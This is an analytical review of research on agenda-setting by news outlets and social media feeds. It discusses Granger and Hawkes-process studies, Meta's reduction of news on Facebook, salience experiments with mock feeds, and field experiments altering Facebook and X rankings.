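News outlets also take issues from one another, which researchers call intermedia agenda-setting. *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (2020) describes how highly regarded outlets influence their peers, and cites a similar influence of the news agency ANP on Dutch newspapers. Later researchers extended the idea to social media, where users may take up issues from the news or prompt coverage of them. *Same Words, Different Meanings* (2023) names other media and the mass audience as two outside sources of an outlet's agenda.

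An issue can pass through several of these groups. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (2018) traces coverage of a missing person's case, which began mainly in *Página 12*, the lowest-selling of the Argentine newspapers in the study. People searched for it on Google and discussed it on Twitter, and the other newspapers took it up as public interest grew. Someone who looked only at Twitter and the other newspapers would have concluded that social media had set the agenda, although a newspaper had started the discussion.

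To find out who leads, researchers usually count mentions of an issue in each place every day and apply a Granger test. The test asks whether one series helps to predict another. For news stories and social media posts about food prices, a simple version is

newsₜ = a + b × newsₜ₋₁ + c × postsₜ₋₁ + error

Here newsₜ is the number of stories today, and the other two terms are the numbers of stories and posts yesterday. If *c* is reliably different from zero, yesterday's posts help predict today's news beyond what yesterday's news predicts, and researchers say that posts "Granger-cause" news. They then swap the two series to test whether news Granger-causes posts. Vector autoregression estimates all such equations together, usually with several days of earlier values.

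But posts can predict news without causing it. Suppose the government publishes inflation figures on random afternoons. People post about them at once, and a printed newspaper covers them the next morning. Posts will then predict news almost perfectly, even though the newspaper would have run the same stories without social media. The test can also miss real influence. If a website publishes a story at nine and people respond by noon, daily counts put both on the same day, so neither series appears to lead.

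When a common cause might explain why companies and news organisations emphasise the same topics, researchers can try to measure it and account for it. *Limited corporate influence on social media news* (Yan, 2025) examined whether companies influence what news organisations cover on Twitter. Topics that involved controversy, harm or large numbers of people attracted coverage whether or not companies posted about them. After Yan accounted for this newsworthiness, companies' attention to a topic no longer had any meaningful influence on the news.

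### Who leads whom

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Social Media* (Kim and Anderson, 2025) adapts the title of McCombs and Shaw's 1972 article, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. The evidence on whether social media sets the agenda or follows it is mixed, partly because researchers have compared different groups.

Barberá and colleagues (2019) used vector autoregression to compare the issues that members of the US Congress and the public tweeted about. Legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, and they followed their own supporters more closely than the public at large. Gilardi and colleagues compared politicians, parties and newspapers on four issues and found that each influenced the others and none clearly led. These two studies come closest to the original theory because they measured attention to several issues.

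News organisations appear to have more influence over how people discuss an issue that is already prominent. Kim, Zhang and Borah's *Second-level agenda-setting effects of news media and public policy on social media* compared news headlines, policy documents and posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube about immigration in the United States during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Attention in conservative media led to more discussion of travel, while attention in liberal media led to more discussion of the border and court rulings. Government announcements had only a small effect, which varied by platform. Including them helped check whether a policy change, such as a new travel ban, had prompted both the headlines and the posts. The results concern which aspects of immigration people discussed, so they don't show that news organisations made people talk about immigration instead of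 something else.

In *Tracing Information Flows in the Hybrid Media System*, Simon, Zannettou and colleagues (2025) collected material from January to June 2022, around the Russian invasion of Ukraine, from four groups: the *New York Times* and the *Kyiv Independent*, nine political leaders on Twitter, four Reddit communities, and the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They sorted it into 548 topics and, instead of using daily counts, fitted Hawkes processes, which are models in which each item temporarily raises the chance of further items, in the same place or elsewhere. The models also include a background rate for items that nothing else in the data prompted. In this study, one item could influence others for up to 12 hours.

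The newspapers led Reddit, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The newspapers' influence on Reddit scored 31.50, while Reddit's influence on the newspapers scored 1.20. Politicians scored 12.62 for their influence on Reddit and 1.36 for their influence on the newspapers. 4chan had little influence on anyone except Reddit, where it scored 3.73.

Simon and colleagues interpret a score of 31.50 as about 31 posts for each article, but it makes more sense as about 31 posts per hundred articles. On their interpretation, each tweet by Volodymyr Zelenskyy would have led to 74 more of his own, which is implausible because their data include only 312 of his tweets. The scores also depend on volume, because a busy forum can produce many posts in response to one article, while two newspapers can publish only a limited number of articles in response to hundreds of thousands of posts.

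A 12-hour window does not rule out common causes either. If a missile hits a railway station, reporters may publish within an hour and Reddit users may post soon afterwards, many of them to share the reports. Those users would get the article from the newspapers but judge for themselves that the attack mattered. And since topics such as refugees, donations and sunken ships are mostly aspects of one war, the results give little evidence of how that war came to outrank other issues.

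### Meta's choice about politics

A platform can also decide directly how much prominence to give politics. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, announced in February 2021 that it would test showing people less news and civic content. It applied the change worldwide by July 2022, and in April 2023 it also stopped the feed from showing several political posts in a row. It ended the policy in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election victory.

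Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, estimated the effect from 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. They could not see how often Facebook showed a post, so they used reactions as a substitute. The table gives their estimates for an average post in periods when their model found distinct levels of reactions, omitting some periods in between.

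| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

Reactions to the news organisations' posts fell by 78% from the first period to the lowest. Over the same years, reactions to 21 pages belonging to shops, restaurants, sports leagues and entertainment companies rose. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, and traffic to the news websites that Talaga and colleagues could check stayed fairly stable. A general loss of interest in news or in Facebook would therefore not easily explain the fall. Some of the fall probably reflects the end of an unusual year, since the first period included both the pandemic and a presidential election, but reactions kept falling long after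 that.

The evidence on the reversal is weaker. Reactions nearly doubled, but the data end five weeks after Meta's announcement, and those weeks included Trump's inauguration. The model's estimate for the start of the rise is also early December, although the margin of error extends to the date of the announcement. Only low-quality and medium-quality outlets gained, so ending the policy did not simply restore what Facebook had shown before.

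Unlike the loop on Reddit, this was a deliberate decision about emphasis, like a newspaper's decision to print fewer pages of politics. But it applied to a whole category, and Talaga and colleagues measured news organisations rather than issues. If Facebook had cut every issue in the earlier example by four-fifths, a user would have seen two posts about food prices, three about immigration and one about the climate, which is 24 fewer posts about public affairs. Immigration would still have come first, with half of the total, so a researcher who compared only the order of issues would have found no change.

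## Whether emphasis in a feed changes what people think important

A feed that gives half its space to immigration is agenda-setting only if its users come to think immigration is more important than they otherwise would. To show this, researchers have to give similar people feeds that differ only in how much they emphasise an issue, then ask them which problems they think matter most.

### Why surveys of users cannot show it

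A survey might find that people whose feeds are full of immigration posts are more likely to call immigration the country's main problem. But they may see those posts because they already care about immigration. Newspapers raised a similar problem, because editors might have been catering to the average reader. The problem is greater with ranked feeds because they are tailored to each reader.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users already think immigration is the main problem and click on posts about it. The ranking model learns from those clicks and devotes 40% of their feeds to the subject, compared with 10% of everyone else's. A survey would then show a perfect correlation between having an immigration-heavy feed and naming immigration as the main problem, even though the feed had not changed anyone's opinion.

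Asking people how many hours they use an app doesn't show which issues they saw, because they may have spent those hours on football. Repeated interviews are less useful than they were with cable television for finding out whether the feed or the person's interest changed first. A feed can adapt to a new interest long before the next interview, as YouTube's sidebar did with the bots, and the feed would then seem to have changed first.

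Experiments solve this problem, but their results can mix the effect of emphasis with the effect of information. A reader who sees ten posts about opioid deaths gets more reasons to worry than one who sees two, so she may be responding to what she has learned rather than to the emphasis. Some researchers have therefore shown people only headlines, or only a statement of how much coverage an issue received.

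### More posts, more importance

In *Agenda Setting through Social Media*, Feezell (2018) describes a longitudinal experiment on Facebook. Participants who saw political information there came to think the issues in it were more important than participants who saw none did. The effect was strongest among people with little interest in politics.

That last result fits poorly with the idea of need for orientation, which implies that people who find politics irrelevant should respond least. But in McCombs's figures, people with little need for orientation also followed less news, whereas in Feezell's experiment, uninterested people saw political posts and responded. Low need for orientation may therefore reduce how much news people see more than it reduces the influence of the news they do see. Alternatively, interested participants may have already known about the issues from elsewhere, so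 a few more posts made little difference.

People do not seem to learn much about politics from posts they come across by chance. Feezell and Ortiz (2019), in *'I saw it on Facebook'*, tested this in two similar experiments and found no gain in political knowledge. A user may thus come to believe that an issue matters without being able to answer questions about it.

Talaga and colleagues measured a fall in reactions to news posts, which suggests that such chance encounters became rarer in the years after Feezell's study. A model trained on engagement may also show the fewest political posts to people who ignore them, the same people whose priorities changed most.

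Comparing some political posts with none does not show which feature of a feed matters. *What to think about* (Cowart, 2020) varied three features of a mock Facebook feed: how often a news topic appeared, where the story came in the order, and whether it carried endorsements. More than 360 Americans each saw one version and answered questions about the importance of issues. Repetition made people think the topic more important, but order and endorsement had no detectable effect. They may still have had small effects, because comparing two halves of a sample this size would usually not detect a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

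*Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience in a News Portal* (Santia, Pingree and colleagues, 2022) reports the longest test of repetition, which ran for 12 days on a news website built for the purpose. The researchers varied the number of stories about an issue and the contents of a sidebar of "trending" or "recommended" stories. Both changed which issues participants thought important, across party lines. This supports the view that partisans can share an agenda when the same stories reach both sides. The effects also spilled over to immigration, which casts doubt on the usual assumption that issues are independent of one another.

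Popularity seems to have mattered in this experiment but not in Cowart's. One possible explanation is that the sidebar worked partly by repetition, because it showed the issue again on every visit, whereas a like count only adds a number to an existing post.

### Headlines without articles

For *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, Bryanov (2023) recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 785 who gave usable answers. Each participant saw three screenshots that looked like Google News, each with eight real headlines that could not be opened. Six of the 24 headlines were about abortion for some participants and about drug abuse for others, and neither group saw headlines about the other's issue. Participants marked the stories they would have read, then listed the most important problems facing the nation.

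Bryanov scored each issue by its place on a participant's list, from 1 for the top to 0.33 for the bottom of a list of three, and 0 if the participant left it out. The emphasised issue averaged 0.065 and the other 0.025. About 10.8% of participants mentioned the emphasised issue, compared with 4.6% for the other, so the headlines swayed roughly one person in sixteen. The difference in scores was about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small, but participants had only glanced at three screens and nobody had prompted them with a list of issues.

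The six headlines also appeared in the upper half of the screen, so this test combined repetition with position. A second test varied only position. The same participants saw three screenshots of technology news, each with four headlines about regulating artificial intelligence and four about cybersecurity, with one issue in the top four places and the other in the bottom four. When participants listed the most important technology problems, about 32% named the issue at the top and 31% the one at the bottom. The scores were 0.264 and 0.248, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

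This is weaker evidence against an effect of position than it looks. The margin of error around the 0.016 difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, which includes the 0.04 from the first test. People also already had firm views on the subject, and rated cybersecurity as more important than AI regulation even when the AI stories came first.

### Borrowed judgement or easy recall?

There are two main explanations for why repetition might make an issue seem more important. One is accessibility, meaning that repetition makes the issue come to mind more easily. The other is the cueing account, which Raymond Pingree and Elizabeth Stoycheff proposed in 2013 and which holds that people rely on someone else's judgement. A reader forms an impression of what the news is covering most, and when a pollster asks what matters, she uses that impression instead of working out an answer herself.

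Cueing makes sense only for someone who thinks coverage reflects importance, a belief Pingree and Stoycheff called gatekeeping trust. One item in the questionnaire that Bryanov adapted from theirs describes news outlets as "carefully deciding which issues or problems are the most important in society". Gatekeeping trust differs from general trust in the media, since a person can trust a newspaper's facts and still think it picks stories to sell copies. Bryanov reports that in Pingree and Stoycheff's experiment, gatekeeping trust affected how strongly people responded to cues, while general trust did not.

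The impression that an issue is getting attention can change how important people think it is, even if they see no coverage of it. In *Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media* (2018), Stoycheff, Pingree and colleagues gave participants the impression that an issue had received frequent attention. This changed the perceived importance of five out of six issues when the attention seemed to come from the news, and four out of six when it seemed to come from Twitter users. For gun control, the effects were comparable to the strongest ones in earlier experiments with television news.

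These results do not rule out accessibility, since telling someone that the news is full of stories about guns also brings guns to mind. A 2007 study by Joanne Miller, cited by Bryanov, is better evidence against accessibility. She measured how accessible issues were and found that this did not explain the agenda-setting effect. Differences in trust also favour cueing, because an issue should come to mind as easily for a reader who distrusts editors as for one who trusts them.

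Bryanov tested this by putting different labels on the same screenshots. Some participants saw "top stories", which suggested that Google and the mainstream media had chosen the stories. Others saw "most viewed" or "recommended", with a note that users had recommended the stories as important. The table shows how much higher the emphasised issue scored than the other issue in the first test.

| Label | Low gatekeeping trust | High gatekeeping trust |
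|---|---|---|
| Top stories | 0.030 | 0.114 |
| Most viewed or recommended | 0.019 | 0.034 |

Only people who trusted editors and saw the "top stories" label responded strongly, as cueing predicts, but the evidence for this pattern is thin. Bryanov reports a p-value of 0.048 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.10. He also did not check whether participants had noticed the labels. The difference between the labels is better supported, since "top stories" had a larger effect in both tests.

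### When readers know a model chose the posts

If agenda-setting works by accessibility, the effect should not depend on whether a user knows how her feed works, and it should fade as other subjects replace the issue. If it works by cueing, a user who knows that a model chose the posts to suit her should change her priorities less than a newspaper reader would. But a user who mistakes her feed for a summary of the day's news should change hers as much as the newspaper reader.

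A third possibility is that people treat a feed as a guide to what everyone else cares about. Bryanov asked participants whether online attention was a reliable sign that a problem was urgent. Those who thought so did not respond more strongly to the "most viewed" and "recommended" labels. He suggests that Google News may be the wrong place to look for this effect, because people don't go there to find out what other users think.

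His experiment did not include a label saying that a model had chosen the stories to suit the participant. An algorithm selects Google's "top stories", but it relays what large news organisations cover. The effect of that label therefore suggests that people can accept a machine's selection as a sign of importance when they believe it reflects journalists' judgements. To test cueing against accessibility, an experimenter could show everyone the same feed, vary the number of posts on an issue, and tell half the participants that editors had chosen the posts and half that a model had predicted their clicks. The extra posts should have less effect on the second group if cueing is at work, and the same effect on both groups if accessibility is.

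### A numbered list

*#TrendingNow* (Zhang and Ng, 2023) tested whether Twitter's trending list, which explicitly ranked topics, influenced 331 students at an American university in March 2022. Each student saw seven real topics from either the United States or Singapore, with short summaries. One group also saw each topic's rank and number of tweets, while the other saw the topics in shuffled order without these figures. The students then ranked the topics three times, by importance to Twitter users, to the general public and to themselves.

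Zhang and Ng compared each student's ranking with Twitter's by using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Seven topics make 21 pairs. A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

| Importance to | US, no ranks | US, ranks shown | Singapore, no ranks | Singapore, ranks shown |
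|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| General public | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| The student | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

For American topics, the list brought nearly four more of the 21 pairs into agreement with it when students judged what mattered to Twitter users, but less than one more when they judged what mattered to themselves. The effects were 1.07 and 0.28 standard deviations, respectively. In terms of the cueing account, the list strongly affected students' impression of other people's agenda (the first step) but only weakly affected whether they adopted that agenda (the second).

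Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Students who saw the ranks had to recall them and then saw them again before ranking the same seven topics, so some may have repeated what they had just memorised. The list also had no more influence for Singapore, although the students knew little about the country and should have relied on the list more.

### Why position may matter less in a feed

In a newspaper, a story's position affected how many people saw it and showed how important an editor thought it was. In a ranked feed, position still affects how many people see a story, but it mostly doesn't reflect an editor's view of its importance.

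Bryanov gives a similar explanation for the weak result of his second test. Google News arranges headlines by time and theme, so participants probably did not think a higher position meant a story was more important. Under the "top stories" label, the issue in the upper half scored 0.074 higher than the other issue, while under the user labels it scored 0.019 lower. Position seems to influence people when they believe someone has ranked the stories by importance.

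Position in a feed also affects which posts a user sees, an effect that experiments with short lists leave out. All eight of Bryanov's headlines fitted in one screenshot, so participants could see both issues whatever the order. A real feed is much longer. Suppose it has four posts about immigration in the first ten places and four about food prices in the next ten. A user who stops after ten posts sees four about immigration and none about food prices. The order has changed how often she sees each issue, and repetition was the only feature that had an effect in Cowart's mock feed.

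Di Marco and colleagues write that changes to ranking and layout can significantly influence the "visibility, reach, and perceived importance of content". The claim about visibility is well supported. The claim about perceived importance is more plausible when a change alters how many posts on an issue people see than when it only reorders posts they would have seen anyway.

### From mock feeds to short video

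Experiments with artificial feeds could overstate or understate the effect of real ones. Participants are paid to look, and many answer the questions within minutes, when an issue is easiest to recall, which could inflate the effect. But they see only a few screenshots, far less than people see in months of daily scrolling. The posts also come from strangers or news outlets, whereas a post from a cousin might show participants that people they know care about the issue.

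Random assignment also removes the personalisation of real feeds. Experimenters give extra immigration posts to participants whether or not they care about immigration, but a personalised feed shows such posts mostly to people who have already shown an interest in the issue and may already rank it among the most important. The average effect in an experiment could therefore overstate the effect of the same posts in a personalised feed.

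Recent experiments are more realistic, but few isolate emphasis. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) studies how rank influences attention in a feed of ten posts from Reddit's r/popular. Participants choose posts, then rate some of them for relevance, trustworthiness and quality. These ratings are of posts rather than issues, and someone can rate a post about food prices highly without thinking food prices are the country's main problem.

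In *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025) ran a field experiment with students and found that short political videos increased negative emotions but had no apparent effect on political attitudes. The result on attitudes concerns persuasion, so it also leaves open whether the videos changed which issues the students thought important.

A much larger field experiment included issue salience among its planned outcomes. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some participants were assigned creators who mostly discussed politics, others were assigned creators who seldom did, and a comparison group was assigned creators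 with almost no political content. Fortnightly quizzes worth $20 kept people watching, and those who could take them watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

The researchers expected progressive videos to make progressive issues more salient. But the videos also contained arguments for one side, and participants who followed either kind of progressive creator moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left on policy compared with those who followed non-political creators. A viewer who ranks health costs higher after watching such videos may have responded to how often the subject came up or to the argument that companies were to blame. The 2023 experiment on X has the same problem, because changing users' feeds shifted their policy priorities but also changed which side's posts they saw.

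*Social Media Viewership Experiment* (Noy and Rao, 2026), a design registered in September 2026, comes closer to isolating emphasis. It assigns people TikTok feeds in which the mix of video types, the particular videos and their order are all random. The main outcomes measure engagement with each video. If researchers ran a similar experiment that varied the share of videos about one issue, and then asked viewers to name the country's most important problems, they could separate the effect of seeing more about an issue from the effect of seeing it first.

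## Field experiments that change how a feed is ranked

Field experiments alter people's own feeds, with posts from friends and accounts they already follow. Some replace a platform's ranking with a chronological feed, and others keep the ranking but move certain posts up or down. Researchers have mostly used them to test whether ranking makes people's opinions more extreme or more hostile, and only occasionally to test whether it changes which issues people think are important.

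### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta employees ran the best-known experiments together during the 2020 American presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the ranked feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook, and a separate group on Instagram.

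Guess and colleagues report that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Andrew Guess, interviewed for Grossmann's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (2023), noted that many things had changed at once, so their net effect was hard to predict. For example, seeing fewer insults might have made users less hostile, while seeing more dubious stories might have made them more hostile.

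In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues made a narrower change over the same three months. They kept the ranked feed but pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups whose estimated politics matched the user's. The 23,377 participants included a control group with unaltered feeds. The table shows the sources of posts in each group's feeds.

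| Source of posts | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Sources with no clear side filled more than half of the feed share that like-minded sources lost, so the treatment only partly tested the effect of hearing from opponents. It had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight, and most estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

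Cunningham (2023) objected that people discussing the 2020 results kept saying "no effect" when they meant "no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations." An effect that small could still matter if it built up over years.

The treatment was also smaller than it sounds. Treated participants saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but for the median Facebook user only 6.9% of content was about politics. If the same share applied to the missing posts, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. Treated participants also partly made up for the change, since they were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

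If agreeable news mainly reinforces opinions, as Bennett and Iyengar predicted, removing some of it might have weakened those opinions. But participants had used Facebook for years, and three months with fewer agreeable posts may not undo whatever effect that had. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues removed agreeable posts instead of adding them, but they warn that adding them might increase polarization more than removing them reduces it.

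### Emergency changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook's ranking had changed partway through the experiment. Around election day, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible. In a separate set of Facebook data, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. The people whom Guess and colleagues had left on the ranked feed therefore probably saw less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the experiment.

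Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could matter:

- With the measures, the ranked feed had 59.1 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in an equally long chronological feed.
- If the measures had cut that number by 24%, it would otherwise have been 59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78.

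The gap would then have been 22%, about half as large. This may overstate the difference, because the measures began almost halfway through the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. But a surge of election rumours could have hidden some of the measures' effect.

According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time. They said their paper had acknowledged that changes to the ranking might affect the interpretation, and that its overall conclusions stood. Random assignment makes the comparison valid for those three months, but it cannot show how Facebook's usual ranking affected exposure.

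The objection may extend to attitudes. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* describes a leaked congressional memo that covers 12 of the 63 measures. Some reduced the reach of likely hate speech and incitement in proportion to the software's confidence, so a post it judged 60% likely to be hate speech would lose 60% of its distribution. If the measures made the ranked feed calmer, taking people off it would have made less difference than usual. This is less of a problem for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the measures presumably applied to both.

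Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not widely discussed the emergency measures, while Meta said it had been open about them. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique of a later paper from the project, reports that the project's evaluator had called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the 2020 experiments tested a feed that no longer exists.

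### Switching X's ranking on and off

The 2020 experiments tested only the effect of removing ranking for people who were used to it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested both removing and introducing ranking on X, without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks.

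Of the 4,965 people who finished the experiment, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked feed. About half of each group switched to the other feed, and they were compared with the people in their group who did not switch. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
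| Shared Republican issue priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The priorities score measures how far a participant favoured issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of one third. The average was 0.378 among participants who stayed on the chronological feed and 0.425 among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, a difference equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step.

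When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events, they found that switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The estimate for switching it off was 0.02, whereas a full reversal would have produced about −0.12. The group for this second estimate was three times as large, so the researchers would very probably have detected a full reversal. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change detectably in either direction.

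### What the ranking showed and whom people followed

The researchers compared the posts that participants' browser extensions had saved, about 268,500 from each feed. The percentages below are raw averages.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
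| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjustment for differences between users, posts from news outlets were 58% less common in the ranked feed, a much larger change than any difference between left and right. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, because 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. But the conservative share of political posts was higher in the ranked feed for both Democrats and everyone else.

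The ranking also affected which accounts people chose to follow. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the ranking on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Most of the new follows were of conservative activists. To isolate the effect of following, the researchers then examined people's chronological feeds. Those of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

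Gauthier and colleagues argue that this explains why switching the ranking off had no effect. People who leave the ranked feed keep following the accounts it introduced them to, so they still see those accounts' posts. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the new following patterns lasted even after people switched back. But nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and later off. One group began following more conservative accounts when it switched to the ranked feed, and a different group did not stop following such accounts when it switched to the chronological feed. A third phase, in which the first group returned to the chronological feed, would test the explanation directly.

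New follows probably don't account for the whole shift in opinion either. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by less than four points, while anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by more than seven. People who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, but people on the ranked feed also saw many posts from accounts they did not follow.

### New priorities or new opinions?

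The rise in Republican priorities looks like agenda-setting. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller says that media typically affect which issues people find important more readily than they affect stable attitudes such as party identification. The experiment fits that pattern, but views on Trump and Zelensky also changed, so there seems to have been some persuasion too.

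Persuasion could even have caused the change in priorities. A user who comes to accept conservative arguments about immigration may rank the issue higher without seeing more posts about it. Partisanship did not change, so people probably did not switch parties and adopt the whole Republican list of issues, but they could still have accepted particular arguments.

Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political side and type of account, not by issue, so their results don't show whether the ranked feed contained more posts about crime than the chronological one. It could have contained fewer, because it left out many news posts. Participants had to rank policy areas against each other, so an issue could also have risen only because another fell. For instance, if most posts about health care came from news outlets, seeing fewer of them might have led participants to rank health care lower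 and inflation higher.

The difference between the parties' responses points towards persuasion. The changes in attitude came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Yet the conservative share of political posts rose more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for the others (from 52.4% to 54.2%). If more posts about conservative issues were enough to make those issues seem important, Democrats should have responded as well. When King, Schneer and White randomised the timing of news articles, Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. Still, the sample on X was too small to compare the parties reliably, and 9.3% is a small share.

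A better test would vary the issue and the side separately. Researchers would add posts calling for stricter immigration rules to one group's feeds, the same number calling for looser rules to another's, and posts about a different subject to a third's. They would then ask participants how important immigration is and, separately, what they want done about it. If agenda-setting is at work, both immigration groups should rank the issue higher than the third group does. If persuasion is at work, the two groups' opinions should move in opposite directions, and immigration might become more important only to those whose posts presented it as an urgent problem.

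### One platform in one summer

The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on come from 1,206 people who had opted out of X's default feed. They were older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, and the effects of switching on and switching off still differed. Reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control one's own feed, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to losing it.

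The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point rise in Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Participants knew which feed they were using, and the researchers had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had kept to it.

X has changed since 2023. Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner, rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts became more visible than progressive ones. Trump survived an assassination attempt the same day, so part of the increase may reflect public interest rather than a change in ranking. The evidence for an effect on opinions and priorities still comes from the 2023 experiment, because the large ranking experiments published in 2026 tested other changes.

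### Moving hostile posts

Switching a whole ranking system on or off changes too much at once to show which posts matter. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) instead tested the effect of moving one kind of post within X's ranked feed. The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

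The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X through a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days the extension left their feeds alone. For the next seven, it worked differently in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

- Among 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group, which cut exposure to them by 91%.
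- Among 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the treated group's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments support each other because reducing and increasing hostile posts had opposite effects. About three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

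These results may not conflict with the null results from Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or by about one post a day. The average participant in the X experiment viewed 158 posts a day, and removing 91% of the hostile ones meant roughly 15 fewer each day. The two teams defined these posts differently, but a post's hostility may matter more than whether its source is like-minded. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the final survey came the day after the treatment ended.

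In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects hold over a longer period and on other platforms. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, another did the same and also demoted toxic posts, and a third added articles from credible news organisations. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties.

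Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. Only the ranking that also demoted toxic posts and the one that added news had significant effects on their own. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. The effect on polarization is tiny, though the extension worked only on desktop computers, not on phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

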